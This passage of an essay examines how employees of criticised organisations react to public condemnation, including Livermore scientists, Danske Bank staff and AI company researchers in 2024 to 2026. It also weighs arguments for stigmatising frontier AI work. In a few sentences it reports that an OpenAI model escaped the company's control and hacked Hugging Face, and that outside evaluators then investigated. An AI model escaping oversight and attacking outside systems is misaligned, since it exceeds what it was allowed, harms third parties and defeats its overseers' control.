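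Secrecy also kept the scientists away from their critics. They often avoided activities that might look suspicious to security staff, such as meetings of peace activists. Even a physicist who was curious about the protesters at the gates and had once been one herself had a reason not to talk to them. Many scientists could not discuss their work at home either. One wife first learned what her husband was working on when she sat in on his interview with Gusterson.

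Criticism from churches was harder to avoid. MIT News reports that some Christian scientists suffered greatly in the 1980s when local churches attacked the laboratory. Yee gives a slightly different account, in which Livermore's local churches took a very different position from their national organisations. In either case, the scientists heard disapproval from people whose moral opinion they respected, which Braithwaite considers a condition for shaming to work. The criticism clearly hurt, but a scientist could be hurt by it and still believe in deterrence.

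A few people did leave. Gusterson compared three scientists who had seen nuclear explosions above ground. One described the blast as a spectacular result, and another had a heavy feeling and continuing misgivings. The third crouched in terror and wet himself. He could discuss the technical details as well as anyone, but he eventually stopped working on nuclear weapons. The change began with what he felt at the test site, not with anything a protester had told him. The United States moved its tests underground in 1963, so later recruits had no such experience.

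Donald King, an administrator, quit and joined the anti-nuclear movement. He thought most employees had come, as he had, because they needed work and the pay was good, and had never thought much about whether the work was moral. King was an opponent by then and may have underestimated his former colleagues. But if he was right, many of them had no firm opinion for the protesters to change, and stayed because they had a decent job.

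Leaving was also difficult because scientists could not always show a new employer their secret work. Gusterson said they had "mortgaged their careers" to national defence. That would make it hard to threaten to resign and give them a strong reason to keep believing the work was worthwhile.

Gusterson credits doctors with much of the peace movement's influence in the 1980s. They could describe in detail what a bomb would do to a human body, which weapons scientists rarely discussed. The doctors were speaking mainly to the public, but their kind of criticism would have given a weapons scientist something specific to think about, which an insult would not.

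### Frontline staff at Danske Bank

Very few of Danske Bank's employees were involved in the conduct that disgraced it. In March 2017 journalists identified its Estonian branch as one of several lenders that had handled money from a Russian laundering scheme. ACAMS, an association of financial crime specialists, reported that the chief executive, Thomas Borgen, announced his resignation in 2018 amid accusations that he had ignored many warnings. Some of those warnings came from inside the bank, so at least some of the internal dissent came before the public condemnation.

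Frandsen and Morsing (2022), in *Behind the Stigma Shield*, followed the bank's frontline employees through the scandal. Staff learned to detach themselves emotionally when people criticised the bank, at work and at home. This detachment, which Frandsen and Morsing call a stigma shield, let them stay proud of the bank and loyal to it, and protect their existing sense of who they were.

Humle and Frandsen's *Meaningful Work and the Voices of Others in Frontline Occupations* describes a large Nordic bank, very probably Danske, that was in the news over money laundering and other scandals. The research lasted 24 months at 14 locations, and the article draws on 41 interviews with financial advisers. One adviser avoided telling people where she worked because everyone had an opinion about the bank. Her husband thought she was a fool not to find another job, but she liked her customers and intended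 to stay.

Another adviser compared the bank to a mother, whom her own child may call stupid but other people may not. This closely matches Hornsey's experimental findings on criticism from outsiders. Advisers also expected some customers to arrive angry, and one said that customers who needed to "throw up" should be allowed to. Most believed that their customers could tell a good adviser from a badly run bank. They may have been right, but customers who did not make that distinction may have moved their accounts elsewhere.

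The hostility followed some employees into their social lives. In 2020, when Danske was also in trouble for overcharging people struggling to repay debts, a Rotary club invited a branch manager to speak at a session titled "The Looting of the Weak Customers". He accepted because he wanted to give the other side of the story, according to Bloomberg's *Danske Staff Hit by Scandal Fatigue Amid Flood of Bad News*.

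Kirsten Ebbe Brich, who represented staff on the bank's board, told Bloomberg that the average employee was tired of it all and that the scandals were affecting people's pride. The bank was also planning large job cuts, which probably also hurt morale. Her account seems to contradict the finding that staff stayed proud. But in *Working with pride in the shadow of shame*, Frandsen, Grant and Kärreman (2025) found that employees lived with both pride and shame without trying to resolve the conflict, which offers a way to reconcile the two accounts. Petersen (2021), in *Who are we now?*, a doctoral study inside the bank, likewise found that people put up with more of this tension than existing theories predicted. The same employee could therefore answer a survey about pride differently on different days.

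### Blaming leaders and siding with reform

Danske's advisers and PB's journalists could both blame the people in charge, but only the journalists fought them, probably because audiences were objecting to the journalists' own work. An adviser could say that the wrongdoing had happened far above her and that the advice she gave in her branch was as good as ever. This was largely true, so she could agree with the critics without having to act.

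Humle and Frandsen also analysed interviews with nine schoolteachers in the same country, whom politicians and the press had accused of not working hard enough. The advisers joked and kept their distance from the scandal, but the teachers were sad and resigned. One no longer wanted to answer when people asked what she did, and another expected fewer enthusiastic teachers in future. Nine interviews can't establish a general rule, but the comparison suggests that criticism is harder to dismiss when it concerns a person's own daily work, and that people who can't dismiss it may become discouraged instead of becoming reformers.

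The cases also differ in whether critics gave insiders a way to agree with them without leaving or betraying their colleagues.

| Case | Could staff blame their leaders? | Did critics offer a respectable way to side with reform? | What staff did |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korean broadcaster | Yes, managers had allied themselves with the government | Yes, both wanted a broadcaster less close to the government | Fought for control of the news, lost, then disengaged or left |
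| Shell | Yes, a new chief executive had changed the strategy | Hardly, campaigners suggested leaking or quitting | Held the company to its own promises, without success |
| Livermore | Not easily, since weapons were the laboratory's purpose | Mostly not, since agreeing meant giving up the work | Mostly carried on, though a few left |
| Danske Bank | Yes, and most had no part in the wrongdoing | Critics asked little of frontline staff | Stayed loyal and detached themselves from the scandal |

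BP's executives are harder to place because they were among the leaders whom other employees could blame.

Open dissent was most common where staff could blame particular managers and appeal to a standard their colleagues respected. In broadcasting that standard was good journalism. At Shell it was a promise the company itself had made, so campaigners don't always have to supply one. Dissenters still lost in both places, because the people they were arguing with controlled jobs and budgets.

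Researchers and journalists did not choose these cases at random. The journal issue that contained the first Danske study also had articles on subjects such as the Hells Angels, abortion clinics and a televised drag contest, according to Cambridge Judge Business School. Organisations like these are interesting to read about but are poor guides to an ordinary company whose staff read some bad press and carry on as usual. The selection probably also makes internal critics look less effective than they are, because if Danske's managers had acted on the first warning from their staff, there might have been no scandal to study.

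## How AI company staff have acted under public criticism

The Shell employees who objected to their chief executive's strategy worked in a division he was already planning to shrink. Top researchers at frontier AI companies are harder to replace, and since 2024 a number of them have publicly warned that their own industry could cause a disaster. Many of these researchers feared AI well before most of the public did, and some of the public's alarm came from them, so their warnings can't simply be credited to outside critics.

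### Resignations up to early 2026

Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude, grew out of a dispute at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI by 2021, and Lazzaro (2024) writes in *AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages* that they thought it was putting commercial products ahead of safety. Few people outside the field had an opinion of OpenAI before ChatGPT came out in 2022, so public shaming is unlikely to explain their departure.

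Other researchers were worried too. In 2022 the research group AI Impacts polled machine learning researchers, and the typical respondent put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe at 5%. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, cites the poll as evidence that recent fears are not new. The poll covered the whole field, not just company staff, but the companies hire from that field.

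In May 2024 Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI, where he co-led a team studying how to control AI systems more capable than people. He said safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". *Employees Say OpenAI and Google DeepMind Are Hiding Dangers from the Public* (Burga, 2024) reported that on 4 June a group of current and former staff published a letter about the dangers of advanced AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said the company was "recklessly racing" to be first, according to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* The group also complained that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements restricting what they could say.

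OpenAI had already faced some public criticism before the letter, but part of it came from insiders, including a former board member who accused the chief executive, Sam Altman, of misleading the board. Staff could also learn about the exit agreements without press coverage.

Another group of insiders spoke out in February 2026. CNN (2026) reported that the head of Anthropic's Safeguards Research team left with the warning that "the world is in peril", and a departing OpenAI researcher worried that the technology could manipulate its users. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) quotes Hieu Pham, who had not resigned from OpenAI, as writing that he could "finally feel the existential threat that AI is posing". Their warnings were about the abilities of the models, which were improving quickly at the time.

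### The letter of July 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of several frontier AI companies published a short statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, after which the technology could improve faster than people learned to understand or control it. They also wrote that competition discouraged companies and countries from slowing down alone. They therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They wanted the option to slow down later but did not call for a slowdown yet.

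A copy of the list that the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) made that day in *Pacing the Frontier* has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. A few days later, the programmer Simon Willison put the number at 1,324. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, as well as a recruiter and an account executive. Fortune (2026) described the list as striking because these companies normally compete fiercely.

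In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi reproduced a count from the first evening that compared the number of signatures with the number of employees on LinkedIn.

| Company | Employees on LinkedIn | Signatories | Share who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5,567 | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 10,473 | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google DeepMind | 10,219 | 199 | 1.9% |

The DeepMind share is probably too high because the signatories included people from other parts of Google, such as its cloud business. Most employees at all three companies did not sign. Some presumably disagreed with the letter and others may never have heard of it, so the other 96% were not necessarily contented.

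Anthropic's staff signed at about three times the rate of OpenAI's. Worried researchers may have gathered at the company with the more cautious reputation, which would explain the difference. But Anthropic's chief executive and several founders had signed, which must have made it easier for their staff to do the same.

The letter was also a mild form of dissent. Its request was addressed to the government, not to employers, and OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it within about a day. Even so, nearly a quarter of the first-day signers withheld their names. They may have feared their managers or online abuse, or just not wanted to discuss it with colleagues.

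Some of the signers' comments were much stronger than the letter. Swante Scholz of Google worried that the company was "contributing to AI race dynamics" that make catastrophe more likely. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, a manager at Anthropic, called building machines smarter than people without knowing how to control them "an insane and suicidal thing to do". Nicholas Joseph, who leads the first stage of training for Anthropic's models, observed that the models did more of the work every month. Other signers had reservations. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI was "a bit conflicted" about endorsing the letter because he distrusted governments with such powerful technology, and his colleague Dylan Moore wanted the United States to keep its lead.

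Several signers wanted to show other people in the industry that they were not alone. Jeff Klingner, a Google engineer, argued that coordination would become possible once staff at the various companies, and in China, saw that everyone else also wanted to slow down. The South Korean television producers who lost faith in their employers also found it hard to admit this to one another. A public list of names makes such doubts much easier to discover.

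In their comments, signers wrote about the speed of progress, competition between companies and the weakness of current safeguards. Outside disapproval was not a common theme. Walker Smith, a data engineer at Meta, mentioned an incident in which an OpenAI model had escaped the company's control and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI software. The hack had become public about a week before the letter appeared.

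The letter's mild wording lost it some support outside the companies. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superhuman AI, accused the signers of "softpedaling" the danger. A blunter letter would have attracted fewer signatures, according to thezvi. Both may be right. An employee can sign a moderate letter and keep her job, and 1,300 signatures on a moderate letter may influence a politician more than 50 on an angry one.

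### Jacob Coxon and the colleagues who stayed

Jacob Coxon signed the July letter as an Anthropic employee. Six weeks later, on 8 September, he announced on social media that he had resigned. He had spent three years training AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and he wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly". He thought OpenAI's staff had not absorbed how much was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first".

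Two senior colleagues publicly agreed with much of this and kept their jobs. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), said there was a more than 10% chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade. He added that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning AI far more capable than people. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

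Hubinger and Marks reacted more warmly than theories about groups closing ranks would predict. Coxon had told an enormous audience that his colleagues were gambling with everyone's lives, so they might have been expected to call him disloyal. But Hubinger and Marks work on how AI could go wrong, and they may have found it easier to agree with him than a salesperson would. Their reaction also fits Hornsey's finding that people accept criticism more readily from a member of their own group, although both men evidently held these opinions already.

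The way Anthropic's staff justify their work may also help them stay. Coxon described them as believing that no rival would be as responsible, so Anthropic had the best chance of building very powerful AI safely. Someone who believes this can accept everything critics say about the danger and treat it as a reason to stay. A cigarette company chemist could not easily use the same argument, because cigarettes cause cancer even when a responsible company makes them.

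Coxon's critics objected that he hadn't revealed anything. Ian Krietzberg, a journalist at Puck News, told Fortune (2026) that Coxon was "not blowing the whistle" on either company, because he disclosed no private information about what they did. This is fair, since Wigand and DeNoble had results and documents that their employers were hiding, whereas Coxon mostly had a judgement about where the technology was going. But his judgement was of some interest, because he said in a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) that senior people expressed more fear in private than to the press.

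Coxon also appealed to other researchers to consider what the next few years would feel like and whether they wanted to take part. He criticised the work they were about to do rather than their character. In Braithwaite's terms, this is closer to reintegrative shaming than to stigma, and it came from a former colleague many of them respected.

### Campaigns inside the companies

*Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, October 2026) described a small group of elite researchers who were challenging executives and influencing company policy. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. Employees also said they had helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. The company backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment,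 a California bill on independent audits.

These researchers had the bargaining power that the Shell employees lacked. Companies competing for talent the previous year had offered the most sought-after researchers pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and an OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives had to take safety seriously to keep such people. In this situation the threat of exit strengthens voice, and OpenAI changed its policies as well as its salaries.

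The researchers may not have caused the changes, though. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company's positions depended on what it was seeing in its own technology. Curi's sources also said executives had adapted to a growing political backlash and wanted to influence rules they now thought were inevitable. Outside condemnation may therefore have mainly influenced managers, giving them more reason to agree with their researchers.

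David Robinson left OpenAI at about the same time. He had led transparency work on its safety team, and he argued in The Atlantic that AI companies should operate more like nuclear plants (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). He had worked on the safety reports for 12 major model releases, and he objected to a culture in which staff hurried from one to the next, assuming they could fix problems afterwards. Nuclear plants and airports, by contrast, are designed so that one person's mistake should not cause a catastrophe.

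### The reasons people gave for leaving

On 5 October, New York magazine published interviews with eight former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* ("Why are top AI researchers starting to defect from their own companies?"), a post on the Chinese blog 不懂经 (2026), summarises the interviews in detail. The eight left in different years and for different reasons. Some feared losing control of the technology, at least one objected to military work, and at least one thought research on job losses would go better outside a company.

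Loss of trust in the people running the companies helps explain the timing of most of these departures. According to 不懂经, the interviewees had known that AI was dangerous when they joined, and some joined for that reason. Kokotajlo recalled that OpenAI's leaders were good at listening to everyone, saying that they agreed, and then doing nothing. Coxon decided to leave after discussing Anthropic's plans for the next year with its head of research. He got the impression that some people there no longer expected government regulation or international cooperation to arrive in time.

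Jeff Wu, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, thought the two companies' arguments led to the same conclusion. OpenAI emphasised how much good AI would do, and so argued for building it quickly. Anthropic emphasised the danger of AI and the irresponsibility of its rivals, and so argued for building it before they did. If Wu is right, Anthropic's staff do unite to some extent, but against competitors rather than critics.

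不懂经 does not report that anyone left because friends or strangers disapproved of the job. People don't always know why they resign, and losing faith in the leadership sounds like a better reason than being tired of arguments at parties. Still, former tobacco employees complained about dinner parties, and these eight people had little reason to hide similar complaints in a long interview about leaving. They did describe a social drawback to leaving. One researcher had asked Kokotajlo who would protect him now that he was nobody, and Coxon said that staying in a laboratory was a way for people to cope with feeling powerless, because they could at least watch the next model being trained.

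Eight people who agreed to be interviewed about quitting are not a fair sample of everyone who quit, let alone of those who stayed. An engineer who left for a higher salary would not have suited the article. Military work may also matter more to current staff than these interviews suggest, since Curi reports that researchers complicated Anthropic's attempt to make a deal with the Pentagon earlier in 2026.

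### Stress and long hours

In *우리가 괴물을 만드는 건가* ("Are we making a monster?"), the South Korean journalist 이 (2026) describes a Financial Times report of 22 September that people who develop and test advanced AI were suffering from anxiety and exhaustion. Several employees of the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests new models, had taken leave or seen a counsellor because of mental health problems. Four people familiar with the matter mentioned the intense work before each model's release and how fast the technology was improving and spreading.

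The institute is an unlikely target for a stigmatising campaign, as its job is to find out whether AI is dangerous. If its staff were also struggling, the stress probably came largely from the work itself. Long hours are another likely cause of stress at the companies. Some employees of OpenAI and Anthropic said that major development pushes could last for weeks and take more than 90 hours a week, according to TechSpot's *Workers at OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta say AI is making their jobs* (2026). Such hours may make employees miserable regardless of public criticism.

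### Whether condemnation came first

The order of events in 2026 only weakly supports the idea that public condemnation produced staff dissent. Dozens of people inside the companies had been talking to Axios reporters for months before Coxon resigned, and had sounded "increasingly spooked", according to *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). More than 1,300 employees had signed the July letter before Coxon posted anything. Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026) reports that Aidan Clark, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, wrote hours before Coxon's announcement that he was asking himself for the first time whether things were moving too fast.

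Much of the public attention came afterwards. *'Gambling with our lives'* (Huamani, 2026) reported that Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with Coxon the next day and said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development. He argued that even "the very people building this technology" admitted the danger, using staff dissent as evidence. Wigand's disclosures had a similar effect on tobacco.

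Staff and the public may also have been reacting to the same events. When a model breaks out of a test and hacks a company, engineers and voters both have a new reason to worry, so their opinions would change together even if neither group paid attention to the other. Engineers would often change their minds first, because they see models before release. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) attributes the momentum behind the July letter to that summer's leaps in capability, which employees had seen more closely than anyone else.

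Public criticism could still have helped. Anthropic and OpenAI had faced years of it by 2026, and an employee who signed a letter in July knew journalists would take the letter seriously. The order of events also doesn't rule out less visible effects, such as an argument with a sister that made someone readier to sign. But the calls aimed most directly at staff came late. On 8 October, for example, Yoshua Bengio urged safety-minded employees to leave frontier AI companies, after Coxon and Robinson had already left.

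A better test would follow employees whose jobs don't involve safety. If Anthropic's accountants and salespeople became more critical of the company after 8 September, especially those whose friends work outside technology, public disapproval would be a more likely cause than anything they had seen in the models.

### Hiring, pay and moves between companies

Lazzaro suggested in May 2024 that engineers might avoid companies that seemed reckless, for fear of being blamed for harmful AI. A stigmatising campaign would reduce recruitment in this way. But her main evidence was Leike's move from OpenAI to nearly the same job at Anthropic, along with the earlier departure of Anthropic's founders from OpenAI. These people had strong opinions about safety, so their moves don't show what an ordinary applicant would do.

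Neither Lazzaro's article nor Curi's 2026 report gives figures on applications, accepted offers or retention, so neither can show that stigma has reduced hiring. Famous resignations are a poor substitute for those figures. If 5% of OpenAI's roughly 10,500 employees left in an ordinary year, that would be more than 500 people, and a dozen more who explained their resignations on social media would hardly change the total. OpenAI had overtaken DeepMind in size by July 2026, as thezvi noted, so it was evidently able to hire, though its size doesn't show how many people turned it down.

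Lazzaro mentioned pay packages of up to $10 million in 2024, and within about a year the best researchers were getting offers worth hundreds of millions. Some of this rise could be a moral wage premium, but scarcity is a simpler explanation, and it would have raised pay even if everyone admired the industry. Finding a premium would require checking whether the companies with the worst reputations pay more than their rivals for similar people.

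Financial incentives also make retention hard to interpret. When Coxon resigned, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, and OpenAI was planning its own sale. An employee who had lost faith in either company might still wait to resign until she could sell her shares. A low resignation rate in those months and a wave of departures after a share sale would therefore both be weak evidence of whether staff felt loyal or ashamed.

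Leike, Wu and Coxon all went from OpenAI to Anthropic, and Wu and Coxon later left Anthropic. Their reasons for choosing Anthropic may have differed, but condemnation of one company can benefit a rival that looks more responsible. When staff move to that rival, the industry as a whole loses nobody, though OpenAI might lose internal critics and Anthropic gain them. If the public came to see every AI company as equally bad, people with doubts could no longer move to a more reputable one, and would have to choose between putting up with their employer and leaving the industry.

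Records of job offers could settle much of this. Coxon's posts brought Anthropic sudden bad publicity on a known date, so a researcher could compare the change in its offer acceptance rate between August and October with the change at large technology companies that do not build frontier models. Filosa used firefighters as a similar comparison group, to separate police departures from the effects of the general job market. Anthropic has these records, but it has an obvious reason not to publish them if its acceptance rate fell.

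### Cooperation with evaluators and regulators

AI companies became more open to outside checks in the summer and autumn of 2026, after public pressure. Following the Hugging Face hack, OpenAI let researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, examine internal records about the hack. On 12 September, four days after Coxon's announcement, Altman said that OpenAI would follow Anthropic in giving outside evaluators more access. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) describes this as a response to the safety concerns. The critics focused on a particular incident and remedy, which gave the company something it could agree to.

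Some staff had been keen to help the evaluators. Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for the METR and Redwood investigation, and his colleague Mikita Balesni had worked on OpenAI's inquiry into the hack. In early October OpenAI fired them and a third employee, Jasmine Wang, for what it called mishandling sensitive information. Wang had signed the July letter and, according to the three, had come up with the term "pacing".

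The two sides disagree about why the three were fired. Balesni said a manager accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations, but that he had never shared company secrets. Korbak said the only reason he was given was how he had communicated with METR. Wang was accused of opening an executive's email, and replied that she had once needed access to the inbox for work and could not get it removed. OpenAI said that all three had broken clear rules more than once, that the violations went beyond their contact with an evaluator, and that it did not fire people for raising concerns.

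METR declined to comment, and outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing the evidence. The effect on other employees may be the same either way. The three warned that their former colleagues were now afraid to raise concerns or work closely with outside groups. An engineer who hears that two people lost their jobs after dealing with METR has a reason to avoid contact with it, even if OpenAI had a good case against them.

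The fear that Korbak, Balesni and Wang described came from their employer, and it is different from staff uniting against outside critics. Korbak and Balesni wanted more contact with outsiders, and all three asked OpenAI's safety leaders in a letter to keep working with independent researchers. OpenAI said it agreed with their recommendations. Threats from members of the public could also make AI staff more secretive, as bombs and vandalism did with some animal researchers.

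Former employees have found other ways to cooperate. Miles Brundage, who led policy research at OpenAI and left in 2024, founded an organisation called AVERI to audit AI companies because he didn't think they should audit themselves. Kokotajlo refused to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI when he left, although he believed he could lose shares he had already earned. He eventually kept them. Like Wigand, both became more useful to outsiders after leaving, so a regulator who counted only current employees would overlook their cooperation.

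Staff who cooperate with safety evaluators may also make a company harder for other outsiders to deal with. A source close to the Trump administration told Curi that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI and that it no longer led on policy, while policymakers complained that AI companies opposed regulation one month and supported it the next. A White House official disagreed and called OpenAI an incredible partner. Campaigners may welcome a company that can't promise the government anything without persuading its own scientists, but an official who wants a quick agreement will probably see it as uncooperative.

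## Arguments for and against stigmatising work at AI companies

Some critics of AI think the public is too kind to the people who build it. Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, argues that moral stigma could slow AI development more than regulation would. Among others who are just as worried, some want safety-minded staff to resign, some want them to stay and speak out, and some want critics to leave them alone. These people mostly agree about the danger, but they disagree about how insiders would react to condemnation and what would happen to the work if those insiders left.

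### Miller's case for stigma

In May 2023 Miller asked whether a public backlash could delay artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual task as well as a person. He thought forecasters were taking it for granted that companies would keep getting the people and money they needed. Lost jobs, AI pornography or violent crimes committed with AI could make the public see AI researchers as evil, and this could deprive the industry of four things:

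- talent, because friends and families would shun AI researchers, who could find well-paid work in fields such as video games or cybersecurity
- money, because investors would avoid AI as some already avoid tobacco and weapons
- suppliers, such as banks, landlords and cloud computing firms that feared for their own reputations
- legal permission, because governments find it easier to ban something the public already condemns.

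Miller took no position at first on whether a backlash would be good, but he later called for one.

Earlier campaigns support his point about law better than his point about money. New laws or taxes followed several of the divestment campaigns that Ansar and colleagues examined, but tobacco companies lost very little investment. Anthropic was still preparing a very large share sale when its researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in protest.

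When a reader objected that AI promised enormous benefits, Miller replied that stigma had crushed other promising fields, including intelligence research, evolutionary psychology and behaviour genetics, the study of how genes influence behaviour. Behaviour genetics is a poor example, because it grew. In 2015 Tinca Polderman and colleagues combined the results of 2,748 publications on twins from about half a century. In 2022 Aysu Okbay and colleagues published a genetic study of educational attainment with about 3 million participants. Hostility may still have slowed the field's growth and steered researchers away from subjects such as race.

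Miller's own description of these fields also weakens his case. He wrote that self-selection had made their researchers unusually courageous and disagreeable, and that they had learned to cope with being disliked. By this account, stigma selected for researchers who could bear it, and they continued their work.

Human cloning is a better precedent, since many governments banned it after a public outcry in the 1990s, but few companies stood to make much money from cloning people. Another reader noted that pornography has thrived despite its stigma. Miller answered that a small crew with a camera can make a pornographic film, while advanced AI needs large investments, scarce specialists and cloud computing, so disapproval can disrupt it in more ways. This is a fair reply, but it makes his argument depend heavily on whether the specialists would leave.

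Miller expected most AI researchers who are sensitive to social pressure to change fields if the public came to regard them as it regards sex offenders or arms dealers. He argued that AI researchers are used to admiration and have had little practice at being hated. Nobody has tested this prediction, because even the police in 2020 did not face stigma that severe. The national police workforce barely shrank under the stigma they did face. How much AI development would slow down also depends on how many researchers are not sensitive to social pressure.

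### Which people to condemn, and how

Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong, supports stigmatising people who work on frontier AI development. He opposes extending the stigma to others associated with AI, such as engineers who build self-driving cars or people who are trying to stop dangerous systems. Miller largely agreed, and wished there were better words to distinguish the two parts of the industry. Miller wanted to target frontier developers because critics can't take away their salaries or shares, but can make their jobs less prestigious.

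The public may not respect Habryka's distinction. Because stigma attaches to a type of person, a campaign against frontier developers could easily end up stigmatising a hospital's software team too. Habryka accepted that the public would never judge responsibility perfectly, but thought critics could at least try to direct the pressure towards the right people.

Miller and other participants also disagreed about whether to condemn people or their work. Miller wanted critics to call AI developers evil, ostracise them, and offer redemption only after months of shame, to those who blew the whistle and joined the fight. Another participant thought critics should call the work evil but not the person, because a personal attack makes it harder for someone to change their mind gradually. Miller replied that a decade of friendly contact between safety experts and AI companies had not worked.

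Most stigmatising campaigns offer no route to redemption. Miller offers one, but Braithwaite's theory and his nursing-home results suggest that it comes too late, because by then the target has no reason to care what the critics think.

After some participants in the debate brought up the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann, an alignment researcher at OpenAI who had lost much of their extended family in the Holocaust called such comparisons abhorrent. The researcher said the comparisons gave them no motivation to deal with the people who made them, but was still willing to talk to other critics. This is one person's response to an extreme comparison, but it is what theories about closing ranks would predict.

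Miller also favoured condemning people because he thought the public would doubt the sincerity of critics who say AI could kill everyone's children but stay friendly with the people building it. Coxon's resignation is a counterexample. *Good people refuse to do bad things* (Antonin, 2026) reports that Coxon did not call Anthropic evil, and that he told the Wall Street Journal its safety work was sincere. His posts still reached a very large audience and prompted calls for regulation.

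### The case for refusing and leaving

Remmelt Ellen, a critic of the AI companies, objected to their safety jobs as well as their other jobs. He asked 80,000 Hours, which advises people on doing good through their careers, to stop listing vacancies at OpenAI and Anthropic among its recommended jobs. Some of these jobs, such as IT support, had little to do with safety. Ellen also argued that safety teams help a company look responsible, which helps it attract idealistic engineers and avoid strict rules. Nine months later, 80,000 Hours had removed one of the jobs he had complained about.

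The recruitment part of his argument is plausible. A safety team might attract applicants, as charitable clients did in Hedblom and colleagues' experiment, but no one has measured this at an AI company.

80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, substantially updated in 2024) judges roles individually. It warns that some may be extremely harmful and that anyone who takes one should be willing to leave.

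Other opponents of these jobs think that safety research often speeds up AI development. Their main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. It helps a company control its model, but it also turned language models into chatbots that people would pay for. These opponents also doubt that a new recruit could blow the whistle in an emergency, because the company may share its most important secrets only with senior staff. A whistleblower also usually gets only one chance, and may wait too long for evidence that would convince outsiders.

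Wigand and DeNoble show that insiders can eventually reveal a great deal. But both were senior enough to see the evidence, and Wigand took about five years to tell a regulator. Ellen said he might accept safety jobs if the people in them blew the whistle on bad practices already under way instead of waiting for a clear sign of extinction.

The most prominent call to leave came from Yoshua Bengio (2026), a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, in the open letter *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. He addressed it to researchers who had trained with him or learned from his work. He admitted that he had long believed what he needed to believe to keep doing research he loved. He thought safety work at the companies was not doing enough to slow a dangerous race and sometimes conflicted with their main goal of releasing the next model.

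Bengio wrote that he was not judging people who stayed, and that access to a company's information and resources was a real reason to stay. He also told readers that LawZero, the non-profit he founded to build safer AI, needed people like them. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to it.

Of the appeals to AI staff, Bengio's letter comes closest to meeting Braithwaite's conditions. Many of its readers respect him and already agree about the harm, and he admits to having made the same mistake. He was also recruiting for his own organisation, though that doesn't make him wrong. There are no figures on how many people left because of the letter.

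Bengio quoted Coxon, who described former colleagues as almost resigned. In Coxon's account, they had accepted that the race was happening and focused on trying to do their own work safely. If Coxon is right, more shame would probably not persuade them to leave, because they already feel bad about the situation and doubt that leaving would change it. A well-funded alternative might be more persuasive.

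### The case for staying

In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) writes that many of his colleagues were "terrified" by the systems they were building. He says they had to choose between stopping, which would let less conscientious people take their places, and continuing, which might mean taking part in enormous harm. Benton left to join METR.

Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in 2025, told Robert Wiblin that people worried about AI should not all avoid working at AI companies. He thought many competitors did not believe in the risks or did not care about them. If everyone who thought AI extremely dangerous stayed away, he said, others would get the investment and much of the talent, and progress would slow only slightly. Karnofsky would welcome slower progress but thought the overall effect would be bad. He has a large financial stake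 in Anthropic because his wife co-founded the company and is its president.

The disagreement depends on how much of the capability and safety work worried staff do, and how much of it the companies would replace if those staff left. Suppose, as a made-up example, that worried staff do 20% of the work on making AI more capable and 50% of the safety work, that all of them leave, and that the companies replace half of the lost work of each kind. Capability work falls by 10%, so a dangerous system that would have taken 10 months takes about 11. But safety work falls by 25%, so by the time the system exists, the companies have done only as much safety work as they would have done in 8.3 months if the staff had stayed, instead of 10 months' worth.

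The result changes if people who leave continue their safety research elsewhere. In this example, leaving is the better choice if their work outside is at least 30% as useful as it was inside. This is why Bengio's offer of jobs matters to his argument, and why it matters whether outside researchers can study the newest models. The example leaves out any political effect of a mass resignation, which could be larger than the effects it includes.

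People who defend staying at AI companies also argue that insiders can influence their colleagues. One replied to Ellen that capability researchers would probably take safety more seriously if they had lunch every day with someone who was worried about it. This fits Hornsey's experiments, in which people accepted criticism of their group more readily from fellow members than from outsiders.

Insiders vary in how much influence they have. Philip Morris's task force had very little. OpenAI's researchers seem to have had more in 2026, but their skills were rare and a political backlash helped them. A junior safety researcher would probably have less influence than they did.

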